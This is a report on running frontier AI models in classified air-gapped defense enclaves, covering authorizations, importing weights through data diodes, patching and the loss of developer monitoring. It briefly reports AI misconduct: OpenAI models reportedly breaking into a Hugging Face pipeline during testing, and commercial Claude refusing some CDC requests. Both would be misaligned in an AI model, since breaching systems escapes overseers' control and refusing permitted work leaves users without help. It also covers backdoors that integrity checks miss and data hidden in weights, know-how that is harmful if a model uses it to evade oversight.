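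In January 2024 the department published a reciprocity playbook. Under it, an official may reject another official's approval if the documents don't fully explain the system's security and the reasons for accepting its risks. Industrial Cyber's *DoD CIO debuts cybersecurity reciprocity playbook to streamline system authorizations* reports that the official must document the refusal and notify the other organization within ten business days.

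Four months later, the deputy secretary of defense intervened with *Resolving Risk Management Framework and Cybersecurity Reciprocity Issues* (2024), which orders officials to reuse tests unless the risk is too great. If officials cannot agree, even with help from their components' chief information officers, they must take the dispute to the Department of Defense's chief information officer, who must report to the deputy secretary every month on the requests for help. The need for this process suggests that refusals to reuse tests are not rare.

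The September 2026 instruction goes further by stating that authorizing officials "will accept this standard evidence to grant reciprocity" when it comes from the department's software platforms. This removes some of their discretion, but only for evidence in standard formats, which the instruction leaves the chief information officer to define.

Incentives probably explain much of the resistance. Officials who accept someone else's assessment answer for any breach that follows, but they are rarely blamed for the delay if they order another test. Refusals can also be reasonable, because a system that was safe on an isolated network may not be safe with more users, more sensitive documents or a new connection.

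Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who directs DISA and defends SIPRNet, described a similar concern in November 2026. *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization* (Harper, 2026) quotes him refusing to let "a corps commander's dirty data" enter the wider network. Stanton was discussing battlefield data, and would let commanders take risks within their own areas if security devices checked everything that left those areas. An authorizing official who receives another unit's AI system has the same reason to ask how far its risks could spread.

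The Army's decision to block NIPRGPT, the Air Force's unclassified assistant, may be a failure of reciprocity, but the public accounts don't show whether the Army had reviewed the Air Force's evidence first.

Google's approvals may be another example. *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* (Palmer, April 2024) announced that intelligence agencies could use the air-gapped Google Distributed Cloud for both Secret and Top Secret work. The Defense Department could then use it only for Top Secret work, and military users didn't get approval for Secret, the lower level, until May 2025. The delay shows that an approval for Secret data in one part of the government did not automatically apply in another. It doesn't prove that DISA repeated the earlier tests, because Google may have applied later or changed the product in between.

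### Adding a rack of TPUs

Suppose the ATO for the enclave in the worked example covers its five GB300 racks. If the agency adds a sixth identical rack, the security staff can check that its firmware, software and settings match the approved ones, update the inventory and record a routine change. The site still needs enough power and cooling, but the assessor has little new to examine.

Suppose the sixth rack contains TPUs. The system owner writes a security impact analysis that identifies which controls the new rack affects.

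| Area | What carries over | Fresh evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Building and staff | Guards, alarms, locks and clearances | Approval of any new pipes or cables through the perimeter |
| User accounts | The login service and need-to-know groups | Proof that the TPU hosts enforce them |
| Logs | Central storage and the staff who review them | Proof that the new machines send complete records |
| Firmware | The site's procedure for approving versions | Signed versions, reference values and a working local verifier |
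| Drivers and compiler | The site's scanning tools, if they run on the new hosts | Scan results, a bill of materials and secure settings |
| Management network | The existing firewalls and administrator accounts | A new network diagram, open ports and changed default passwords |
| Memory clearing | The rule that compartments take turns on whole servers | Tests on every kind of memory in the rack |
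| Supply chain | Purchasing and inspection rules | Serial numbers, custody records and photographs of a known good board |

The management network needs particular care because administrators use it to restart machines, replace firmware and read sensors even when the operating system is off. An intruder there could bypass most other defenses. A TPU system may also have software that controls optical switches, which the GPU racks don't have. The assessor should check that nobody can reach the management network from a user's workstation. Staff should also monitor the rack's traffic for several days, because software from an ordinary cloud may keep sending requests to its vendor's servers.

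The team can test memory clearing with harmless data under an interim authorization. One job fills the memory with a known pattern and ends, then a second job under a different account searches for that pattern. The team should repeat the test after crashing the first job, because cleanup that runs when a job exits normally may not run after a crash. It should test both the main memory and the small on-chip memory, where Trail of Bits found leftover data.

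The rack needs a new authorization if it is a significant change. NIST's guide to the framework, Special Publication 800-37, defines this as a change likely to have a substantive effect on a system's security or privacy. It lists a new hardware platform as an example, but only if the platform meets that test. A sixth GB300 rack normally would not meet it. The TPU rack probably would, because it brings new firmware, new drivers, a new compiler and new management equipment at the same time.

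The agency can keep its existing evidence after a significant change. The assessor can focus on the last column of the table, and the authorizing official can sign an updated ATO for the larger boundary. If a cloud company owns the enclave, it has to take the change to DISA first, and its customers' officials then decide whether DISA's new findings are enough for them.

### A new model version

The Department of Defense guide requires an authorization to operate (ATO) for the hardware and software that host an AI model, which it calls the infrastructure layer, but not for the model itself. The model goes through a shorter review called Assess Only, and the team adds the results to the evidence for the system that will run the model.

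Those results include who supplied the model, what is known about its training, and the findings of scans and security tests. The team also adds a software bill of materials where it applies. Staff must scan for vulnerabilities whenever they add a model. According to the guide, adding a model to an approved system "will typically not require a new system authorization", but the authorizing official makes the final decision.

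Nearly all the controls carry over to an updated model of the same size that runs on the same serving software. The team needs evidence that the model file is the one the developer released and that the model still performs acceptably. Google Cloud's list of services covered by its IL6 authorization is consistent with this approach, since it names Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash without version numbers. Google could presumably replace one version of Flash with the next without changing the public list, though DISA may track versions privately.

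Other changes that arrive with a new model can affect security much more than the weights do:

- The model needs a newer driver or serving program, which must go through its own scans.
- Users can now upload images or audio, so the system has to process file types that attackers often use.
- The model can run code, send messages or change records in another system.
- The agency has tuned the model on documents from another compartment.

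The third change is the most likely to need a new authorization. An assistant that only writes answers can mislead an analyst, but an agent with write access can also delete the analyst's files. If the agent reaches a system outside the enclave's boundary, the guide also requires an agreement that describes the connection and each side's authority. An agency could trigger an authorization review by giving new tools to a model it has used for a year, even though the weights are the same.

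Tuning on new documents may also change the system's category. The guide recommends that owners review a system's outputs at least at every reauthorization to check whether it now handles more sensitive information than they planned for.

### How long approval takes

Public sources give the dates when companies announced approvals or opened services, but seldom the date when an assessment began. The intervals below therefore also include engineering, contract talks and time spent waiting for a convenient date to make the announcement.

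| Case | Level | What the interval measures | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Distributed Cloud | Secret (IL6) | From its Top Secret approval in April 2024 to its IL6 approval on May 28, 2025 | About 13 months |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Unclassified (IL5) | From OpenAI's announcement to the start of service | 203 days |
| GPT-5.2 in Microsoft's classified clouds | Secret and Top Secret | From public release to availability | About a month |
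| Amazon's Secret cloud for contractors | Secret | Amazon's work with two defense agencies before the service opened | Several years |

*Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance* (Palmer, 2025) reports that Google's portable appliance reached IL6 on the same day as the full platform, so the Google documentation that still lists the appliance at IL5 is apparently out of date. The April 2024 announcement listed translation, speech and text recognition but not Gemini, which suggests that Google added Gemini after the platform already had Top Secret approval.

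The best publicly documented delay involves an unclassified deployment, ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. Vincent reported that officials said in December 2025 that ChatGPT would soon join Gemini on the platform. It opened almost nine months later, about eight weeks after OpenAI's early-July target. Tucker attributed months of the wait to security testing, but neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has published the results.

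The first version of ChatGPT on the platform offered chat, files, projects and custom assistants, with other features to follow. A staged release like this can shorten the first approval because the assessor has less to examine, but users must wait past the opening date for the full product.

Microsoft, whose service already had approval at both levels, had the shortest interval in the table. This suggests that the first approval of a service takes most of the time, although Microsoft's years of work with OpenAI may also have helped. The Pentagon's target of fielding new models within 30 days of their public release is plausible for an enclave that already has the hardware and approvals, but much less so for one that doesn't.

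### Whether the delay is worth it

A slow approval is expensive if the machines are already on site. At the commercial rates quoted earlier, the worked example's 360 GPUs would cost $4 million to $9 million over 203 days (360 × 203 × 24 hours, at $2.31 to $5.00 an hour). The model would also be about seven months old when the first analyst used it. The agency could avoid much of the cost by collecting evidence during construction.

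Delay can also create security risks, because staff who know that a commercial chatbot would finish a task in minutes may be tempted to use it without permission. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) links the September instruction to officials' concerns about leaks from such use. The instruction bans putting non-public code, diagrams or documentation into generative AI services unless the services run on the department's systems and have its approval. Staff can follow that ban more easily when they have an approved alternative.

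Assessments do find serious faults. In September 2025 the Army's chief technology officer rated a prototype command network from the defense companies Anduril and Palantir "very high risk", according to a memo that Reuters reported the following month. The memo warned that any authorized user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their clearance, and that the Army could not see what users were doing. One application had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. The Army later said it had dealt with the problems.

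Excessive access would be especially harmful in an AI system. A person with too much access has to know what to look for, but a model with the same access can search every document and summarize the results for someone who should not see any of them.

Officials have published no figures on how many serious faults their assessments find, or how many of those come from a second or third assessment of the same system. The available cases support keeping the first close examination of new hardware and connections, but give much less support to repeating it for each new agency when the system and its use are the same. Critics therefore have a stronger case against failed reciprocity and slow paperwork, which the reforms also target. If automated evidence works as planned, it could shorten approvals and catch problems that appear after the assessor leaves.

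### What the controls do not test

Most of the controls concern access to the model and the integrity of its software. A system could meet all of them and still give an analyst the wrong location for a ship. An SI-7 integrity check can confirm that the weights match the file the developer released, but it would not detect a hidden behavior planted during training, because the released file would already contain it.

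The Department of Defense guide leaves questions of model performance to other people and documents, mainly the Pentagon AI office's Responsible AI Toolkit. Authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", though test results should inform their decision. This makes some sense, because a security official may be unable to judge whether a summary of naval reports is good. But an ATO is therefore only weak evidence that a model is fit for a particular job.

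The official controls added for AI have become more detailed. An early set covered training data, inputs, outputs and the models themselves. David McKeown, then the department's chief information security officer, told Federal News Network that the set was "a little bit more vague" than usual, "but it's a start". The 2025 guide links controls to particular attacks in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI. These attacks include poisoned training data, attempts to reconstruct a model from its answers, and floods of misleading inputs.

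Most of the guide is advice. Teams can choose the measures that suit their systems, and according to the guide, no single set of criteria is yet sufficient for every model. The September 2026 instruction makes part of the guide binding. Components may use AI services to write the department's proprietary software only if those services meet the guide's requirements. Suppliers must also promise not to train outside models on the government's data or prompts.

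On the civilian side, NIST released a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI in December 2025, according to the National Law Review. The draft is meant to help organizations manage AI risks, but it does not replace the controls that a classified system needs.

The instruction also comes closer than the security controls to requiring tests of how a model behaves. For each AI-enabled capability, a component must define measurable benchmarks, confirm before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and keep checking them during use. Each component chooses its own benchmarks and decides what is satisfactory, so two components could reach opposite decisions about the same model. Because the requirement appears in a section on AI in software development, officials may disagree about whether it applies to an analyst's chatbot.

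Agents make this gap more serious. In November 2026 Stanton discussed a reported incident in which OpenAI's models broke into a data pipeline at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's internal testing. He told Harper that the defenses that keep an AI system out of a network are the same whether or not anyone intended the attack. That is a good argument about outside attacks, but a model inside an enclave already has an approved account and access to documents, so its authorization should also limit what it can do there. For example, an agent that only needs to read reports should have an account that can't change or delete them.

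## Bringing models and software across the air gap

An enclave can't download a new model's files. In the worked example, the weights alone take up one terabyte. The model also needs serving software, drivers and often hundreds of smaller packages, and one missing package can stop it from starting.

### An import from start to finish

Neither the Pentagon nor the intelligence agencies appear to have published a procedure for importing frontier models. The steps below adapt common practice for isolated networks to the needs of a very large model.

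1. The developer builds the release on an unclassified network, fixes every package at an exact version, and checks that the system starts with the internet unplugged.
2. The developer lists every file with its size and hash, signs the list, and adds a software bill of materials.
3. On an unclassified staging machine, the agency's staff check the signature and scan the files for malware and known flaws.
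4. They carry the files in on an approved drive or disc, or send them through a one-way device or cross domain solution.
5. Inside the enclave, a quarantined machine recomputes the hashes, compares them with the signed list and scans the files again.
6. Staff put the software images in the local registry and the weights in a store that only the serving software may read.
7. They test the model on the spare rack.
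8. They release it to a small group, then to everyone, and keep the old version on disk in case they need to go back.

The developer's public key, which staff use to check the signature, should reach the enclave separately from the files. Otherwise someone who replaced the files could replace the key too.

The model's answers inside the enclave will rarely match the developer's word for word, so staff test it by comparing scores. Chips add numbers in an order that varies with the hardware and the load, which changes the rounding. This can change a token early in an answer, which can change the rest. On 500 questions with a true accuracy of 80 percent, the standard error is about 1.8 points (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500). A one-point drop could therefore be chance, but a ten-point drop suggests a wrong setting or a faulty driver.

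### Drives, discs and data diodes

For years, staff often moved software onto classified networks by burning it to discs and carrying them over. DISA (2025) called this "sneaker-net" when it announced that its software development service had approval to use a faster method, a cross domain solution from Amazon. According to AWS's *sample architectures*, Amazon's service can move compiled code as well as ordinary files between clouds at different classification levels.

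A terabyte of model weights would fill about 1,400 CDs but fits on one portable drive. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) treats removable media as a temporary connection between the two networks, because malware can cross with the files. The drive also holds a complete copy of the developer's weights. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* require customers to track custody of any media that hold Google's models and to limit who can copy them.

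According to AWS's *What is a Cross-Domain Solution?*, data diodes, or one-way devices, commonly use a single strand of optical fiber. The sending side has a light source and the receiving side has only a detector, so no software fault can reverse the flow.

Ordinary file transfers don't work over a one-way link, because they require the receiver to confirm each piece. A diode system therefore has a computer on each side. The outer one accepts the file in the normal way, ends that connection, and sends the contents across in a form that needs no reply. The inner one reassembles the file and passes it on.

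Very large files are a problem because the receiving side can't reply. When it falls behind and its buffer fills, it drops new files without warning the sender, according to OPSWAT's *Cross-Domain Transfer (Data Diode)*. OPSWAT, which sells these devices, advises customers to split large files before sending them.

Suppose staff split the weights into 1,000 pieces and each piece has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting lost. The chance that all of them arrive is 37 percent (0.999 to the power of 1,000). If staff send everything twice and the failures are independent, the chance rises to 99.9 percent, but the transfer takes twice as long. Most systems would instead add repair data, which lets the receiver rebuild a few lost pieces.

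A diode does not inspect what it carries, so malware can still get in, but it can't send anything out by the same path. GCSB's *19.4. Diodes*, from the New Zealand government's security manual, recommends monitoring the volume of data that crosses, because a sudden change may be a sign of an attack. Every model import would set off an alarm based on volume unless the security staff knew the schedule.

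### Why weight files fit poorly with content filters

A content filter takes a file apart, removes whatever doesn't belong in that type of file, and builds a clean copy. A Word document might lose its macros and hidden comments but keep its text. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends changing a file's format where possible, since this can disable malicious content that scanners miss.

That method fails with model weights because changing even one byte invalidates the developer's signature. A human reviewer can't help much either, since nobody can tell whether the weights are correct by reading a trillion numbers. Encryption makes the problem worse because the Australian guidance requires a cross domain solution to open and inspect encrypted data, while a developer that encrypts its weights wants them to stay encrypted until they reach the protected server.

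An agency could build a simpler filter for weights. The weights should come in a known format, with a header that gives the size of each table. The filter can check that the header is valid and that the sizes add up to the length of the file, so nothing extra is attached at the end. If the weights are encrypted, software inside the protected virtual machine could make the same checks before loading them.

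These checks would not find data hidden in the values of the weights. An attacker who changed only the lowest bit of 1 percent of the example's weights could hide 1.25 gigabytes, far larger than most malware. The hidden data would do nothing until another program extracted and ran it, so the software that arrives with the weights needs the closest inspection.

British guidance has moved away from relying on a single appliance between two networks. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes cross domain work as an approach to a whole data flow. The NCSC is also retiring its older patterns for importing and exporting data, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. For a model, the data flow could combine the signature, the format check, the quarantined machine and the final tests.

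### Which files can run code

| File type | Contents | Can it run code when a program loads it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | A short header and raw numbers | No, unless the program that reads it has a bug |
| GGUF, common for open models on small machines | Numbers, settings and a template for laying out conversations | Not directly, but the template is a small program that the server should run with restrictions |
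| ONNX | Numbers and a list of mathematical operations | Normally no, but some models need extra libraries that can |
| Older PyTorch files, in Python's pickle format | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Yes, unless the loader blocks them |
| Python scripts supplied with a model | Programs | Yes |
| Container images, drivers and compiled models | Programs | Yes, this is their purpose |

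An agency can require safetensors for weights and ask the developer to convert any pickle files before signing the weights. It shouldn't rely on a restricted loader alone. In 2025 PyTorch's maintainers fixed a flaw that let a malicious file run code even when loaded in restricted mode.

The agency has to transfer some executable files, because the model needs serving software. OPSWAT says disk images, container archives and firmware bundles are difficult or impossible to inspect with traditional tools. It describes an isolated area where staff can open such files and, if necessary, destroy them before anything reaches the main network. The serving software poses most of the malware risk, even though it would be only 2 percent of the transfer if it took up 20 gigabytes.

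### How long a terabyte takes

One terabyte is 8,000 gigabits, so sending it takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit a second and about 13 minutes at ten. Real data diodes can be slower. OPSWAT lists a 100-megabit tier, which would take 22 hours to send a terabyte, and a gigabit tier that moves files at 500 megabits a second, which would take 4.4 hours.

The table adds the other machine work. The scanning and hashing speeds are assumptions, and the testing speed comes from the earlier estimate for one GB300 rack.

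| Step | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute hashes outside | 1 gigabyte/s | 17 minutes |
| Scan outside | 200 megabytes/s | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| Send through the diode | 1 gigabit/s | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Scan again inside | 200 megabytes/s | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| Verify hashes inside | 1 gigabyte/s | 17 minutes |
| Copy to the servers | 10 gigabits/s | 13 minutes |
| Run 5,000 test questions of 9,000 tokens each | 134,000 tokens/s | 6 minutes |
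| Total | | Just under 6 hours |

Human review takes much longer than the automated steps. If analysts read 500 of the test answers and spend five minutes on each, they need about 42 hours, or a working week for one person. Import schedules can add more time. At a site that accepts transfers only on Tuesdays, one failed hash check could delay the import by a week.

An import of a week or two is short compared with most of the documented approval times. ChatGPT's approval for GenAI.mil, which has no air gap, took 203 days. Replacing a one-gigabit diode with a ten-gigabit one would save two hours. An agency that wants new models sooner should spend its money on people who can test them and prepare the security evidence.

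### What stops working without the internet

| What normally comes from the internet | What goes wrong | Local substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Packages and software images | Installations fail, and so do restarts that download something | A local registry and package mirror |
| License checks | Software stops, sometimes weeks later when a stored license expires | An offline license file or a license server inside |
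| Certificate revocation data | Software refuses valid certificates or accepts revoked ones | Imported revocation lists and a local certificate service |
| Time | Clocks drift, logins fail and logs disagree | A time server on the classified network, or a GPS or atomic clock |
| Telemetry (usage and fault data sent to the maker) | Programs wait for replies, and the maker never learns of faults | Local dashboards, with outside reporting turned off |
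| Web search | The model answers from old training data or guesses | A search of classified documents and imported copies of reference works |
| Packages for code the model writes | The code fails when it tries to install them | An isolated workspace that uses the local mirror |
| The developer's separate safety filters | Requests fail or go through unfiltered | A local copy of the filters on the enclave's accelerators |

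Some of these faults appear long after the launch. An ordinary server clock might drift by 1.7 seconds a day. Kerberos, a common login system, by default rejects a computer whose clock is more than five minutes off, so logins could start failing about six months after the clock was last corrected. By then, staff may not connect the failures with the missing time server.

The agency has to decide what its software does when it can't check whether a certificate has been revoked. Rejecting the certificate may take the model down whenever a new revocation list is imported late, but accepting it lets an attacker keep using a stolen one. A sensible compromise is to accept a revocation list up to a fixed age and warn staff well before it reaches that age.

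Web search is the hardest online service to replace. Many commercial assistants look up recent facts before answering, and an analyst may not realize how much the model's accuracy depends on this. An enclave can import news and reference pages every day, since text files are small and document filters handle them well, but the model can search only what someone chose to import.

The cheapest way to find missing dependencies is to rehearse on an unclassified copy of the enclave. The developer or the agency builds the copy, blocks its internet connection and runs it for a few weeks. The firewall logs every attempt to reach an outside address, and engineers can resolve each one while they can still search the web for help.

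### How far classified models lag public ones

No public list gives the model versions on classified networks, but announcements allow a few comparisons.

| Model | Classified system | Public release | In classified service | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Amazon's Top Secret cloud | June 2024, updated in October | January 2025 | 3 to 7 months, depending on the version |
| o3 | Venado at Los Alamos | April 2025 | By August 2025 | Up to 4 months |
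| GPT-5.2 | Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds | December 2025 | January 2026 | About a month |

The typical lag is probably longer, because companies tend to announce only their fast deployments. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters in September 2026 that users of the Maven platform had seen "newer versions" of ChatGPT and liked them much better than Anthropic's models. He gave no version numbers, so the remark shows that updates reach Maven but not how quickly.

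Air-gapped customers sometimes get a finished product before connected customers do. Google Cloud announced in April 2025 that Gemini would come to Google Distributed Cloud, its platform for customers' own premises. Gemini became generally available to air-gapped customers 140 days later, while connected customers still had only a preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). A site may still need new hardware or approval before it can use Gemini.

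Analysts can easily notice when a classified model is less capable than the one they have at home. Delays in security patches are harder to see and may be more dangerous. Much serving software is open source, so attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. The air gap keeps most attackers from reaching an unpatched server, but an insider or a malicious imported file could still exploit it. Digital Watch reports that NCSC's new guidance takes into account the use of AI to find weaknesses, which could shorten the time between a fix and an attack.

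If an enclave imports patches once a month and needs five days to test them, a fix waits 20 days on average and up to 35. Google's terms require customers who run the air-gapped platform themselves to install each release within 30 days of notice, so an enclave on this schedule could sometimes breach the contract. Google also disclaims liability for harm caused by a customer's failure to update.

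Patches should have a faster route than models. A 5-gigabyte update crosses even a 100-megabit-per-second diode in under seven minutes, and staff can test it with the model they already use. Sites will still have to replace old models eventually, because new serving software stops supporting them. Old models can also be a security weakness. Developers train newer ones to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents, and a site can't add that training with a software patch.

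It can be reasonable to wait a few weeks before importing a new model, because commercial customers may find faults in that time, and because a model that is better on average can be worse at one agency's work. These reasons don't justify delaying an urgent patch.

### The Pentagon's 30-day target

In an AI strategy memo of January 9, the Department of War (2026) ordered the Pentagon's AI office to arrange a schedule with developers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". It also made this target a primary criterion for buying models in future.

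This requires the office to make it possible to put new models into service within 30 days, and buyers to give that speed weight when they choose a supplier. It doesn't require every new model to meet that deadline. The paragraph calls for rapid updates "across all echelons" but doesn't mention classified networks. Elsewhere the memo says GenAI.mil should bring leading models to staff at all classification levels.

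No public report measures how often the department meets the 30-day target. The clearest miss is on GenAI.mil, where ChatGPT became available on August 31, 234 days after the memo. Every model OpenAI released between the memo and the end of July therefore missed the target there. The version added in August may have been new enough to meet it, but public accounts don't identify that version. Microsoft delivered GPT-5.2 in close to 30 days, but did so in the same month as the memo, so the memo probably didn't cause it.

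If a site already has suitable hardware and approved software, allowing a day for the import and a week for reading test answers leaves about three weeks for the security review and a gradual release. Developers could also deliver the weights before the public release, but they might hesitate because each early copy gives thieves another chance to steal an unreleased model.

The memo also creates pressure to cut the testing. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and it sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. Some of those requirements probably waste time. But the import takes hours, so once an agency removes the paperwork, testing is the main step left to shorten. An agency could protect the tests by keeping the old model running until the new one passes them.

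### Why so little comes back out

Anything that moves to a lower classification needs a review to confirm that it contains no secrets. An error report from a chatbot may include the question that caused the error, and a copy of a server's memory saved after a crash may contain hundreds of conversations.

Checking for secret words can miss data hidden inside valid data. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that there are practically unlimited ways to hide data like this, and that a cross domain solution can only reduce how much gets out. It also describes human reviewers as unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, especially in long or frequent files. Volume is another problem, because spending 30 seconds on each of the 120,000 requests in the worked example's busiest hour would take 1,000 hours, and even a 1 percent sample would take ten.

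A short report in a fixed format is more practical. It might contain 50 numbers a day, such as software versions, error counts and response times, with a permitted range for each. At four bytes each, the numbers total 200 bytes a day, or 73 kilobytes a year. A spy could still hide a list of names in that much data, so the agency should also round the numbers and send only the ones the developer needs.

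Models tuned inside a classified system almost never leave it, because they may have memorized secret documents. Google's standard terms accordingly bar Google and unauthorized third parties from using a model that a customer has fine-tuned, even after the contract ends. But Google still owns the rights to the tuned model, and government customers must delete it when their order ends unless they have agreed otherwise. Google claims no ownership of a customer's adapters, apart from any Google property they contain. An agency that wants to keep its work should therefore check before tuning whether it will produce a tuned model or an adapter.

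Developers lose less training data than one might expect, since Google's terms already forbid training on customers' data without permission. They lose more of their ability to diagnose problems. A commercial developer can see within hours that a new version refuses too many requests or fails on long documents. When the model runs in an enclave, the developer may hear of the problem weeks later, by phone, from someone who isn't allowed to describe the document. It also doesn't learn which tasks the analysts find most useful, and it gets few of the records that could reveal misuse.

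The usual workaround is to reproduce the fault outside the air gap, using invented documents of the same length and layout. If the fault appears, the developer's engineers can fix it with their normal tools and include the fix in the next import. If it appears only with the real documents, an engineer with the right clearance and need-to-know has to visit the site. That engineer can fix the problem there but may not be allowed to tell colleagues what caused it.

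## Repair, monitoring and control once the system is running

The best-known count of accelerator faults comes from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused about 59 percent of the interruptions. At the same rate per chip, a single job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour.

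*Story of Two GPUs* (Shengkun Cui and colleagues, 2025) studied 11.7 million GPU-hours on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on the H100 as on the older A100, but other critical parts of the H100 were more reliable. The paper estimated that large systems need about 5 percent extra capacity to cover failures. No similar count for GB300 racks appears to be public, so the estimates below use Meta's rate.

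### Why inference copes better with faults

All the chips in a training job work on the same step, so one fault stops the whole job. The operators replace or bypass the broken part, go back to the last saved copy of the weights and repeat the lost work. A common rule sets the time between saves at √(2 × the time a save takes × the average time between faults). If a save takes 10 seconds and a fault happens every half hour on average, the job should save about every three minutes.

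In inference, a fault stops only the replica it hits. In the worked example, a rack would be answering about 250 requests at the busiest time. If the rack failed, the serving software could send those requests to another rack, which would read the input again and restart the answers. Some users would wait perhaps 20 seconds longer. Inference does not change the weights, so nobody has to repeat days of computation.

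Fine-tuning jobs inside an enclave are also fairly unlikely to be interrupted because they are small. At Meta's rate, a one-day job on a single 72-GPU rack would have about a 3 percent chance of interruption.

A chip that produces wrong numbers without reporting an error is harder to deal with. Meta recorded six such cases. In an enclave, the first sign might be an analyst's complaint about a strange answer. A site can look for this fault by running the same few test questions on every rack each day.

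### Repairs in a classified room

At Meta's rate, the example's 360 GPUs would have a GPU fault about every ten days, or 36 a year. There should be fewer replacements than faults, because a reset clears some faults.

In an ordinary data center, a technician swaps the faulty part for one from a nearby warehouse and sends the old one back to its maker. In an enclave, the technician needs a clearance or an escort, and the replacement has to pass the site's checks on custody, seals and serial numbers. If a new board arrives with newer firmware than the authorization covers, staff have to load the approved version. If the site uses confidential computing, its local verifier also needs the new GPU's certificate.

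These delays matter because the example has only one spare rack. If every GPU fault took a whole rack out of service until it was repaired, the chance of a second rack failing during a repair would be about 8 percent for repairs that took a day and 43 percent for repairs that took a week. With two racks out, the other three could process about 400,000 tokens a second, which covers the average load in the busiest hour but not the bursts. Operators can reduce the risk by restarting a damaged rack without the faulty tray, since the other 17 trays have far more memory than the model needs.

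The site also needs its own stock of parts. If a replacement tray takes four weeks to order, inspect and approve, the site can expect about three faults in that time. If faults occur at random, six spare trays would be enough about 98 percent of the time.

### Parts that cannot go back to the maker

The National Security Agency's *Storage Device Sanitization and Destruction Manual* (2020) treats parts differently depending on whether they keep data without power. Removing all power is enough to clear ordinary working memory, including the memory on a GPU. Solid-state drives keep their data, so staff must grind them into particles no larger than 2 millimeters.

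An accelerator board has both volatile and non-volatile memory. Its small flash chips store firmware and settings and may hold other data. An official could in principle let the board leave the site after staff removed those chips, but the manufacturer would then have trouble testing it. A cautious site will destroy the whole board.

If a four-GPU tray costs $200,000 (an assumed figure), destroying one after each of the 36 faults would cost the site about $7 million a year. Replacing individual boards instead of whole trays would reduce the cost. The site should also agree on warranty terms before it buys, because makers normally expect to receive a failed part before they send a free replacement. Some server companies sell contracts that let customers keep failed parts.

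The maker also loses information, because it can't examine the broken chip to find out whether the whole batch has the same defect. The site can still send it an error code and a failure count in the kind of fixed-format report described earlier.

### What the developer can no longer see

Commercial developers watch for misuse while their models run. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, describes more limited monitoring on Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's model for national security customers. On the commercial version, safeguards detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes step in. On Claude Gov, a safeguard gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the safeguard can't block anything or change the model's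 behavior.

The enclave's own staff therefore have to do much of what a developer does in its own cloud.

| Task | Ordinary cloud | Classified enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting misuse | The developer scores requests and compares patterns across many customers | A local filter can score requests, but only the government sees the results |
| Stopping a user | The developer blocks an answer or closes an account | The agency suspends the account, and the developer may never know |
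| Updating a safety filter | The developer can change it for everyone within hours | Staff import, scan and test the update, which can take days or weeks |
| Withdrawing a faulty model | The developer switches customers back to the old version | The site reloads its stored copy after someone notices the fault |
| Investigating an incident | The developer's engineers read the logs | Cleared staff read them and may have to describe the fault without the details |

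### Substitutes for the developer's monitoring

One substitute is to put the developer's cleared staff at the site. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company received Top Secret clearances for its facilities and staff after an 18-month vetting process. Cleared engineers can recognize faults that an agency's administrators might miss, but need-to-know rules still limit what the engineers can see and report.

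Local classifiers, small models that score requests for signs of misuse, don't need outside staff, but they do produce false alarms. Suppose one request in 100,000 is misuse, and a classifier catches 90 percent of misuse but flags 0.1 percent of harmless requests. In the example's busiest hour, with 120,000 requests, it would flag about 120 harmless requests and one real case. At five minutes per flag, one reviewer would need about ten hours to check that hour's flags. An agency could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for flagging, but it would miss more misuse.

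The classifier also has to suit the users' work. The court order describes how, in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Analysts who study weapons or write cyberattack tools would frequently trigger a commercial filter.

Government reviewers can read the logs with full knowledge of the mission, which a company usually lacks. But they are less independent, and an agency that reviews its own logs is more likely to look for leaks and misbehaving employees than for unwise orders from its own leaders. An inspector general, who investigates an agency from within but doesn't report to the office running the AI, could also sample the logs. Someone must also be clearly responsible for acting on the findings. In November 2026, Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm to Vincent who was directing the Maven program.

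Some employees of AI developers doubt these arrangements are enough. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the researcher Andreas Kirsch, who resigned from Google in October, told the BBC that Google's oversight of military and classified uses was not meaningful or sufficient. Google replied that it checks public-sector contracts against its AI principles and gives employees ways to raise concerns. But a contract check happens before deployment, so it can't show how people later use the model.

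### What Google agreed to

Google's agreement with the Pentagon is not public, but *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* (Urwin, 2026) summarizes the terms reported by The Information. The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement includes language against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over how the government uses the models. Google must also adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

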